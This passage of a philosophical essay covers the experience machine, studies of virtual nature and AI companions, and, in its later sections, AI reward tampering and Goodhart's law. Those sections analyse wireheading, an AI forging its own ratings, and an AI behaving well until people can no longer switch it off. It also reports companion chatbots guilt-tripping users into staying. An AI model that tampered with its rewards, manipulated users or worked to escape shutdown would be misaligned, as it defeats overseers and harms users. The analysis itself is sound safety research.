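So far both camps have assumed that nothing in the machine is real. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this assumption for virtual worlds in his book *Reality+*. *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) summarises his view as holding that virtual reality is genuine reality, and that if we turned out to be living in a simulation, there would still be chairs and tables in it. A virtual chair would be a real thing made of a computer's data instead of wood. In 1989 Nozick noted that someone might ask whether the machine's experiences make up a real world, but he set that question aside as separate from whether plugging in is best.

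If Chalmers is right, whether the machine satisfies a desire depends on what the desire is for. It could satisfy a desire to write a novel, because a novel is a sequence of words and can exist in a computer's memory as well as on paper. If you compose every sentence yourself inside a simulation, you have written a novel, and the operators could print it. The same is true of playing a game of chess or writing a mathematical proof.

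Nozick's machine doesn't allow this, because you choose the experiences in advance and the machine plays them to you. It might give you the impression of rereading a brilliant page when there is only a feeling of brilliance and no page. Nozick doubted that a person on the machine would make any choices. Bramble answers that an operator could instead build a machine that offers you better options than life does and leaves the choosing to you. A person writing in that simulator would be a real author.

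Whether the desire for a friend is satisfied in a virtual world depends on who else is there. Nozick considered a shared machine that gives everyone a coordinated piece of the same illusion, and he thought this less objectionable than being alone in the machine, though still objectionable. If the person you talk to every evening is another user, Chalmers's view makes it easy to say that you have a friend and meet them somewhere. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But if the machine generates your friend and nobody is conscious behind the face, the reality of the virtual face doesn't satisfy your desire, because you wanted someone to like you. The same doubt arises about artificial companions outside the machine.

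Other desires are for particular things outside the virtual world, and Chalmers's view doesn't show that virtual things can satisfy them. If you want to cure your sister's illness, curing a virtual patient who looks like her won't satisfy that desire. John won't be content with virtual gum trees either. They may be real as virtual objects, but he wanted trees that had grown for centuries without anyone's help, and these have existed only since someone ran the program.

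Someone who has spent her whole life in a simulation is a harder case. She learned the word "tree" from virtual trees, so arguably she has wanted virtual trees all along, and she gets them. Nozick's user is different because she formed her desires before she entered the machine.

### What people say they would choose

For a long time, philosophers relied on their own and their students' reactions to the experience machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked 72 American undergraduates the question in reverse. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that there has been a mistake and your brain has been in an experience machine all along. You can stay connected and forget this conversation, or go back to your real life.

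Among students who were told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave the machine. Among those told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, only 13% wanted to leave. Those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly.

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, virtual or not. The Monaco result supports him best, because those students could have had both reality and riches, and half of them still chose to stay. A simple hedonist wouldn't predict this result either, if life in Monaco is more fun than being a student. But the groups were small. If De Brigard divided the students equally, each percentage describes 24 people, and the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13% as his result, but that figure comes from the prison story and makes people look far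 more indifferent to reality than they were overall. Staying can also be rational, because people who leave lose everyone they know.

Weijers's 2014 survey tried to remove the status quo altogether. Rowland (2017) reprints the wording in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and on society, assume that the machine works perfectly, and say which choice would be best for Boris.

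Of 82 people, 54.5% chose the machine for him. When Weijers gave Nozick's original story to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in. The difference is huge, but it doesn't show that hedonism is right. The margin of error for the 54.5% is about 11 points either way, so Weijers can't tell whether a majority favours the machine. And if most people believed that only pleasure matters, far more than half should have chosen the machine, because the story makes life in it so much more enjoyable.

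Rowland noticed that someone could choose the machine for Boris and still think reality is good for people, if they thought pleasure mattered more. He therefore reran the survey, changing the case so that Boris knows he will be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

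The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this study is badly undermined because it didn't let people answer that both lives are equally good. It also objects that Boris gives up no pleasure for reality, so even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose the real life in case reality has some value. The first objection seems too harsh, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most gave some account of why reality matters in itself. The second objection is better, and it means the survey can show that people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

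Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, suspected that a tank full of electrodes was too artificial and disruptive, so they compared the machine with an experience pill. According to the encyclopedia's account, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. When offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, 89% were willing to take it. But the machine and the experience pill differ in more than how artificial they are. The experience pill changes how you feel but not how you perceive the world, so you could take it and go on writing a real novel and seeing your real friends. You would give up having feelings that suit your circumstances, which many people may accept even if they would never accept an imaginary family.

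In a more recent survey, published in 2021, Kelly Inglis removed the virtual world instead. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, and asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. But her question is about the future of the world, so a person could answer no on moral grounds while thinking that each user would be very well off.

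### What a survey can show about well-being

A majority's preference for something doesn't make it good for people, so the more careful argument from such surveys is an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. The surveys are most useful for testing that inference. If the preference for reality had stayed near 84% however the question was asked, it would have been hard to attribute to fear or habit. It fell below half when Boris was choosing and the machine was much more fun, and rose to 90% when the machine and reality were equally fun. People seem to care about both reality and pleasure, and they also care about not losing the life they have. That makes Nozick's original result weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once thought, but it doesn't show that only feelings matter.

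Asking trained philosophers instead wouldn't settle it. Löhr found their answers only slightly more consistent than other people's across different versions of the story.

Surveys are more directly useful to a desire theorist. If what is good for you depends on what you want, your answer is evidence about your own well-being, whatever the majority thinks. It isn't very strong evidence, because people who change their answer when the scenario describes a pill instead of a tank may not have had a settled desire before being asked. But the theory still gives a reason to ask each person, and to expect that some would be better off in the machine and others wouldn't.

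### Two instructions for the same machine

If engineers tell a powerful AI to make people feel satisfied, Nozick's experience machine is close to an ideal solution. The AI would have no reason to ask permission, since a person it connects to the machine in her sleep would feel as content as a volunteer and would avoid the distress of deciding.

If the instruction is to satisfy people's desires, the same tank would satisfy a neighbour who wanted only the thrill of writing a novel, but not the woman who wants to write one. The AI would have to find out in some detail what each of them wants. A result machine that writes the book and publishes it under the woman's name would satisfy her if she wanted the book to exist, but not if she wanted to write it.

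The two instructions are also hard to tell apart by asking the people they affect. A woman in the tank who believes she has finished her book would report on a questionnaire that she got exactly what she wanted and was very satisfied.

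## Do engineered substitutes draw the same responses from people?

The argument for plastic trees assumes that an artificial environment can draw the same responses as a natural one. Psychologists have tested this by giving people screens instead of windows, or chatbots instead of someone to talk to, and measuring the effect on their heart rate, mood or loneliness. Surveys about the experience machine, by contrast, ask people what they would choose.

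A substitute can fall short in three ways that are easy to confuse. Visitors to an artificial forest might enjoy it less than a real one from the first minute. They might enjoy it just as much until they learn that the trees are plastic. Or they might enjoy their first visit even knowing this, but be tired of the forest by their tenth. Better engineering could make the forest more enjoyable, but visitors who are told the truth will still know it is artificial. A fifteen-minute experiment can't detect boredom that takes months to set in.

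### A window, a screen and a blank wall

Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008), in *A plasma display window?*, tested 90 students in a university office. Thirty faced a glass window with a view of nature, thirty a high-definition plasma screen showing the same view live, and thirty a blank wall. Each student waited five minutes, did four small tasks such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, then waited again. Hearing the instructions for each new activity raised the students' heart rates slightly, so the researchers could measure how quickly those rates fell again.

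Heart rates recovered faster in front of the window than in front of the wall, but the screen was no better than the wall. According to a summary by The Center for Health Design (2015), which gives no effect sizes, students were as likely to look at the screen as at the window but looked at the window for longer. Their heart rates fell faster the longer they looked at the window, while time spent looking at the screen made no significant difference.

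The comparison has some weaknesses. The screen was hard to install and remove, so the researchers ran all the screen sessions before the window sessions and couldn't assign students to the three conditions at random. Only the window let in daylight, which may help people recover regardless of the view. Thirty people per group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from the screen.

According to The Psychologist, the researchers suspected that the screen failed mainly because students knew the view wasn't as "real", not because of its picture quality. That may be right, but this experiment can't show it, because everyone who faced the screen knew what it was and also saw a flat picture in which near objects didn't shift against far ones when they moved their heads.

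### Calmer but not more cheerful

Later experiments often used headsets that surround the viewer with a 360-degree picture. *An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) combined six experiments, four of them with headsets, that compared a real place with a simulation of the same or a very similar place. The experiments had 24 to 82 participants each, mostly young adults, and the simulations lasted 5 to 40 minutes. Participants rated their good and bad feelings on a standard questionnaire before and afterwards.

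Positive feelings rose in the real places and fell during most of the simulations. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means the average person in the real place gained more than about four in five people in the simulation did. For negative feelings, the gap was only 0.28 standard deviations in favour of the real places and could easily be due to chance.

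Fan and Baharum (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *The effects of digital nature and actual nature on stress reduction*. They pooled ten studies with 886 participants and found that digital nature relieved stress as well as real nature did. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.12. More immersive technology didn't change the result.

The two findings are compatible because they come from measuring different things. The positive feelings on Browning's questionnaire include being alert, active, excited and inspired, and people can calm down without feeling any of these. One of the six experiments, with 82 participants, found both patterns. *A systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of virtual reality nature effects* reports that positive feelings improved outdoors but not in the headset, while negative feelings and a skin measure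 of stress fell by similar amounts in both. A headset may therefore be enough for someone who wants to unwind, but not for someone who wants to feel alert and inspired.

The direction of the gap in positive feelings is more certain than its size. The gap stayed large when Browning and colleagues left out any one experiment, but they rated the evidence as moderate because there were few studies and the results varied. Participants knew whether they were outdoors, and those who got the headset may have been disappointed. The outdoor groups usually travelled to the site, which could have cheered them up before they arrived. In one experiment, the headset gave 19 of 26 people symptoms like motion sickness. None of the experiments made people tired or stressed beforehand, so the results may also understate how much a simulation can help someone who badly needs a rest.

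### Robot dogs

A robot pet has to behave like an animal as well as look like one. *The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature* (Kahn, Severson and Ruckert, 2009) includes photographs of someone meeting AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The person approaches it a little nervously and is startled when it moves, much as people are with an unfamiliar dog. So a robot can draw the same response as a real dog, at least for a few seconds.

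It is less clear that robots can keep people company. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) notes that reviews of many experiments found no significant reduction in loneliness from robot pets, although some studies of older adults had more promising results. Those reviews found no significant benefit from animal therapy either, so they don't show that robot pets are worse than living animals.

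Kahn's book *Technological Nature* covers screens, robots and similar substitutes for nature. Its chapter *Adaptation and the Future of Human Life* (Kahn, 2011) concludes from his group's research that such substitutes are "better than no nature but not as good as actual nature". The plasma screen result alone supports only the second half of this, since the screen did no better than the wall.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

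AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. De Freitas and colleagues tested one in April 2023, using a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. They recruited people online and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after fifteen minutes of one of five activities. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
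|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 lower |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 lower |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 lower |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 lower, not significant |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 higher |

The AI reduced loneliness about as much as the person did. However, the person was a stranger paid to take part, so we can't tell from the experiment how a chatbot compares with a friend. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

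Only 37% of the people the researchers tried to deceive believed they were talking to a human, and the researchers analysed only those who did. These people were the loneliest group at the start and may have differed from everyone else in other ways. The table is therefore only tentative evidence that it hardly matters whether people think they are talking to a human.

In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave three chatbots the same underlying model, GPT-4, but different instructions. The caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. The formal assistant lowered it by 2.1, and a chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect. On another 100-point scale, people rated the companion 70.6 and the assistant 24.9 for making them feel heard.

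De Freitas and colleagues say that these systems can't feel concern or care. If so, people felt heard even though nobody was listening in the ordinary sense. The companion's users weren't deceived about this, and one participant in another experiment enjoyed having "someone (or something...I guess?)" listen. So a lower loneliness score doesn't show that someone who wanted another person to care about her got what she wanted.

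### The same reply with a different label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of labelling a reply as human-written while keeping everything else the same. Across nine studies, 6,282 people received sympathetic AI-written replies to emotional situations in their lives, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Their ratings fell when they suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI.

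Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these studies as a course project. In the original study of 725 people, the human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao found an effect of 0.47 with a different AI model and 272 people. On average, both of Zhao's groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10, so people still liked a reply they knew came from a machine.

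The label had little effect on whether Zhao's participants thought the writer understood them, but more on whether they thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. Rubin and colleagues similarly found the largest effects with replies that emphasised sharing and caring. People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood their problem, but less willing to believe that it sympathises with them.

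According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people rate unlabeled AI-written text as more empathic than text written by humans, but give it lower ratings when they think it comes from an AI. They also tend to prefer human empathy when they have a choice, even if they have to wait for it. The headset simulations of nature did worse at lifting people's mood, and a better picture might help. The AI's replies, however, are already good enough, and their ratings fall because of information about who wrote them.

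Labels can affect responses to nature too. *Comparing Real and Virtual Nature Exposure on Cognition, Well-Being, and Brain Activity* describes an experiment in which people heard the same ambiguous sound, but some were told it was a waterfall and others that it came from industry. The description affected both their brain activity and how relaxed they felt. This makes it more plausible that Kahn's students recovered slowly because they knew the view was on a screen. A direct test would have to show people identical views and tell only some of them that the view is on a screen.

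These results support Elliot's prediction that telling people something is a copy changes how they respond to it, though the change, a third or a half of a standard deviation, is much milder than he expected. But people may care more about the origin of a forest or a friend than about who wrote a single message from a stranger.

### After a week, a month or longer

De Freitas and colleagues also asked people to talk to a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week. Among the 314 who completed every session, loneliness was 0.20 standard deviations lower after a chat than before it, and chats were still followed by a drop on the seventh day. But loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group of 362 people who only answered the questions. De Freitas (2026) later reviewed this work in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and called the relief "acute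 rather than durable", meaning that the chats helped each day but did not build up a lasting benefit.

That may be just as true of a daily chat with a human stranger. De Freitas describes one trial that compared the two and found that texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. However, the human pairs had briefly met face to face, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. An engineer could give a chatbot better memory, but it still couldn't introduce anyone to its other friends. De Freitas suggests this is one reason a human peer might help more.

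The largest trial over a longer period is a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

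On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The regression coefficient was −0.02 in both cases, on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socialising. Since everyone used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays or the season, caused these changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10), after adjusting for their starting scores. But they chose how long to chat, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might become lonelier and chat more as a result. The trial also randomly assigned people to different topic conditions. Those given personal topics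 finished slightly lonelier than those given a free choice, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The trial gives little reason to think that a few minutes a day does most people much good or much harm.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being through less contact with people. We would expect this pattern if companions comfort people at first but gradually replace their friends, but we might also see it if people already drifting away from their friends keep using companions for longer. The claim that AI companions work at first and then fail is therefore plausible, but it has weaker support than the finding about labels, because researchers could assign the labels at random.

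An AI companion can also make people want more AI companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how eager an AI was for a relationship with the user. People who talked to the more eager versions stated a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 percentage points (interval 3.2 to 8.5). The effect was greatest when the AI was moderately eager. In the terms used for the forest park, such a companion is a surrogate object that also produces altered evaluators.

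Continued use isn't good evidence that people are satisfied, either. De Freitas reports that all five companion platforms in an audit used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with members of the general public, these tactics significantly increased engagement. A company that counts minutes of use would record the extra time as a success, even if the user stayed only out of guilt.

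### When a poorer place becomes normal

People who get bored with a substitute can give it a lower rating. Kahn describes a slower process that might not show up in ratings, which he calls environmental generational amnesia. Children take the natural environment they grow up with as normal. As adults, they notice what disappears during their own lives, but not what was lost before they were born. Their children then take the poorer environment as normal. Biologists call this a shifting baseline.

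Kahn, Severson and Ruckert apply the idea to artificial nature. They worry that as people get used to less real nature and more technological nature, each generation will expect less from a full human life. In Mongabay's *Replacing natural experiences with technology hurts humans and the natural world* (2009), Ruckert gives the example of robot and virtual pets, which were beginning to replace children's contact with living pets.

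Satisfaction ratings would fail to record the loss if visitors compared the forest park with the park they knew as children, because the ratings would measure how fast the park was getting worse rather than how much worse it had become. Suppose the park loses a tenth of its remaining trees in every generation, and each generation takes half a point off its rating for that loss. After seven generations, more than half of the original trees have gone, but visitors still take off only half a point. If the losses then stopped, the next generation would give the park full marks.

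If Kahn is right, planners wouldn't need Krieger's lessons, because children who grow up in a poorer place learn to accept it. The visitors in this example give sincere ratings, and nobody deceives or drugs them.

Measuring mood before and after a visit would avoid part of the problem, because it compares people with themselves an hour earlier instead of with a standard from childhood. Researchers could take people who grew up with simulations into a real forest and find out whether it cheers them up more than a simulation does. But they could do this only while real forests still existed. If people had adapted so completely that the forest no longer affected their mood, researchers would find no difference.

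Kahn argues that people who have adapted to life without real nature may still be worse off without it. People who move next to a freeway eventually sleep through the noise, for example, but it can still put their bodies under stress. The example is convincing because the damage to their health doesn't depend on whether they notice the noise. To make the same case about nature, Kahn needs evidence that its absence still harms people after they have stopped missing it. He thinks people need rich contact with nature for their physical and psychological well-being, but the short experiments with screens and headsets can't show that this need survives a lifetime of adaptation.

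The evidence for the generational claim is limited. Kahn cites a 1982 study by Evans, Jacobs and Frager, which found that people who live with air pollution for a long time become less likely to notice it. Those people adapted within their own lifetimes, whereas generational amnesia is about what people learn to expect as children. Testing the claim would require asking people of different ages about the same place and checking their answers against historical records, since older people may remember the past as better than it was. In 2009 Kahn, Severson and Ruckert described generational amnesia as a concern and an area for future research. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments on mood and labels don't establish it.

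The same uncertainty affects ratings of artificial company. De Freitas cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 31% said conversations with AI were at least as satisfying as those with human friends. A rise in that figure over the next twenty years could mean that AI companions have improved, or that teenagers have come to expect less from their friends.

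## Why would an AI that maximises a satisfaction signal choose a proxy?

Both an artificial forest and a well-kept real one can earn high ratings, so high ratings alone don't explain why the AI in the forest park would use plastic trunks or put mannequins at the gate. One explanation is that the AI can change the ratings directly, and recording a perfect score is easier than growing a perfect forest. Another, which applies even if the AI never changes the ratings, is that searching many designs for the highest score tends to select one that scores better than it deserves.

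Distinguishing the two is useful because they need different remedies. A good lock on the ratings file might stop the AI from rewriting it, but wouldn't stop the AI from providing a plastic forest that visitors sincerely rate at five.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an agent whose observations pass through a "delusion box". At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any of them, including the part that carries the reward. Ring and Orseau base the agent on AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run, to find out what the best possible reward-maximiser would do.

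Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, which means seizing control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and neglected their food.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's probability that a working box exists, and let r be the average reward it would get by leaving the box alone. If it uses the box and the box exists, it gets 1 every time, so using the box is worth at least P. If it doesn't use the box, it gets r where a box exists and at most 1 where none does, so honesty is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The box is the better choice whenever

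P > rP + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work at the park yields an average of 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If it yields only 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.67. An AI with a harder job therefore needs less evidence of a loophole before exploiting it becomes the better choice.

These thresholds favour honest work, because they assume it would earn a perfect 1 wherever there is no box. If honest work earns 0.8 whether or not there is a box, the box is the better choice once P exceeds 0.8. An agent with a long future can also try the box for a day, losing at most a day's reward. If the box is there, exploring can raise P as close to 1 as necessary.

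The same paper considers an agent that wants to reach a goal once, as early as possible, and judges success by its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking the right observations takes three steps and honest work takes ten, faking them has the higher expected value once P exceeds 1/2⁷, which is less than 1%.

Hibbard (2012) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, although they are written formally. Ring and Orseau assume, for instance, that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident in the box as the argument requires. A reward-maximiser with that confidence, though, only has to calculate which option yields more expected reward.

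One of their agents doesn't keep using the box, because it aims to learn as much as possible about its environment and learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Hibbard objects that such a specialised goal doesn't help people who want an AI for some other job. For example, a knowledge-seeking AI that manages a park might well cut down the forest to see what happens.

### Why forging beats honest work

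Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't know whether it can control its reward. Africa and Ting (2026) remove that uncertainty and prove a stronger result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They assume that the agent can tamper in every situation, that tampering always brings the maximum reward of 1, and that the expected reward of any honest action is at most some number r below 1.

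With γ again discounting later rewards, an agent that tampers at every step collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can do better than this. Now suppose the agent takes one honest action and then does as well as it possibly can forever after. It gets at most r now and at most γ / (1 − γ) later. Tampering from the start beats this by at least

1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r.

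With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, an agent that tampers from the start collects a total of 10. If it takes one honest step first, it collects at most 9.8, and if it stays honest forever, it collects at most 8.

Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward, a set-up they also tested on two small models. The model maximises its reward by giving itself full marks whatever the quality of its answer, so the reward gives it no reason to write either a good answer or a bad one. Similarly, an AI that writes its own ratings gains nothing by either watering the forest or cutting it down.

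The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. If honest work could also earn a perfect 1, forgery's margin over it would be zero. The owners might try to remove the margin by capping the reward, so that any rating above 0.8 counts as 0.8. Honest work would then tie with forgery on good days, but it would still lose on rainy ones.

The AI also has to be able to keep tampering. Suppose inspectors catch a tampering AI with probability d each day and switch it off permanently. Tampering every day is then worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d)), while honest work is worth r / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, honest work is worth more once the daily risk of detection is above about 2.8%. If γ is 0.99, a risk of about 0.25% is enough, because a more patient AI has more future reward to lose.

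On this calculation, inspectors don't have to be very good, but it treats d as fixed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a capable enough AI would try to change it. If the only risk in tampering is that people may switch the AI off, the plan with the highest reward may be to behave well until they no longer can. Years of honest behaviour would then be weak evidence that the AI would never tamper. Ring and Orseau reach a related conclusion when they let the environment alter or delete the agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, the best reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its reward is already perfect and it only has to stay able to collect it.

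All these results describe the behaviour that earns the most reward. A real system might never discover the tampering action, and the results don't show whether training produces systems that pursue reward at all.

### Where a signal can go wrong

Africa and Ting count an action as honest if it affects the reward only by changing the state of the world. Drugging the park's drinking fountains is honest by this definition, because it changes the visitors and the button still accurately records what they press.

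Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to show more exactly where an AI can interfere. These diagrams have squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows for causal influence. For the park, the main path would be:

the AI's action → the forest → the visitors → the recorded ratings → the ratings program → the reward

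An agent can raise its reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. If there is no such path, the agent has no incentive to interfere. It may still have no incentive when a path exists, because its influence may be too weak to matter or may not raise the reward.

Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains the program, and the information the program receives. Suppose the park's ratings program learns from a panel of visitors how to turn each day's records into a score.

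| What the AI tampers with | What this could look like in the park |
|---|---|
| The reward function | The AI edits the ratings program so that every day scores five |
| The feedback that trains it | The AI keeps the harshest critics off the panel |
| Its inputs | Mannequins press the button at the gate |

They illustrate these with a small grid world where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that change what the reward function counts. The best policy for a standard reward-maximiser is to make both rocks and diamonds count in its favour, then push both into the goal area. In another version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The agent covers its whole field of view with them, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without moving any diamonds.

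An agent that tapes pictures over its lens can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to do so when the agent and the reward function share observations, and that the incentive is stronger when they don't. The forest park is the dangerous case, because an AI that watches the trees through its own cameras and gets its reward from the gate can fill the gate with mannequins and still see clearly.

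The drugged fountains lie on the path through the visitors. Everitt and colleagues would probably treat them as tampering, because they say the same of social media algorithms if these influence users' emotions to get more likes, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested. On their account, what counts as tampering depends on the designers' assumptions as well as the arrows, and the park's owners assumed that visitors would be sober.

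The plastic forest is harder to exclude because it raises the reward through the forest and the visitors, as the owners intended. Everitt and colleagues leave this kind of problem out of their definition of tampering, so a defence that only blocks tampering would not prevent it.

### Picking the best-rated forest

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise the measure. Selection alone can produce this effect.

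Suppose the AI draws up many designs for the park and can predict the average rating each would get. We can split the rating into two parts. The value is the rating visitors would give if they knew all about the design and had thought it over. The error is everything else that affects which button they press, such as free ice cream or a plastic trunk that passes for oak. Both are in points above or below the average design. If they are independent and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero, the expected value of a design with signal s is

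s × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)),

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If value has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and error one of 0.4, the fraction is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16), or 0.36. A design that scores a full point above average is then only 0.36 points better than average, and the other 0.64 is error. No tampering is involved. A human manager who sorted the designs by predicted rating and took the top one would choose the same park.

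Searching through more designs makes the error larger. The best-rated of ten designs will score about 0.77 above average, of which 0.28 will be value. The best-rated of a thousand will score about 1.62, of which 0.58 will be value. The owners overestimate the winner of the larger search by more, but they also get a better park. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Among the highest-scoring designs, the signal becomes a poor guide to which is best, yet their average value keeps rising. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up the literature as showing that the gap between a proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure, which happens here even though quality is rising.

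Things get worse if value and error are related. Paving the woods keeps visitors' shoes clean and may also kill the roots, so features that inflate the ratings could be the same ones that damage the forest. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to this case. With c for the covariance of value and error, which is negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, the fraction becomes

(var(value) + c) / (var(value) + var(error) + 2c).

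They show that value rises with the signal as long as value varies more than error does, but in the park, error varies more. If c is −0.1, a strong negative relationship, the fraction is −0.01 / 0.05, or −0.2. A design that scores a point above average is 0.2 points worse than average, so the AI damages the park simply by choosing the design visitors rate highest.

### One enormous error

The cap of five on ratings limits how far a single error can mislead, but many other signals have no cap. Suppose the owners reward the AI each time someone shares a photograph of the park, and that value and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 100 shares. Suppose also that one design in 10,000 contains something absurd, such as a badly made plastic squirrel, that adds thousands of shares whatever the forest is like.

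If the AI picks at random from the top 1% of designs, nearly all of them will be ordinary good ones, with an average value of roughly 190 shares above the norm. If it instead requires at least 1,000 shares above the norm, an ordinary design has less than one chance in a trillion of qualifying, so practically every design that passes has a squirrel. Squirrels are no more common in good forests than in bad ones, so the expected value falls back to about average.

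In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Returns on financial assets are a well-known example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required signal rises without limit, expected value returns to its overall average. This is because a very high total of value and error most likely comes from one enormous error on top of an ordinary value, whereas if both were light-tailed, it would usually mean that both were high.

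"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the AI does no better than if it hadn't optimised at all. But Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which value falls to its minimum, because the largest errors occur where value is lowest. A forest fire that looks good in photographs would be an example. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. Tail weight isn't the only factor, though, because in Majka and El-Mhamdi's case value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

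Light-tailed error alone doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is also independent of value, and value has no upper limit, a harder search can raise expected value without limit. They also give an example in which this fails without independence. Suppose ratings are accurate for very good and very bad designs but vary widely for middling ones, with errors that are normally distributed and average zero at every level of value. The very highest scores still belong mostly to middling designs, because a huge error on one of these is more common than extraordinary quality.

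These theorems are relevant to the penalty for drift in RLHF, which is meant to keep a language model away from answers that the reward model misjudges. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost exactly as before, except that one answer in a million scores five million. The average reward then rises by five, but the penalty hardly changes because the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Training wouldn't necessarily find such a model, since many others also score well.

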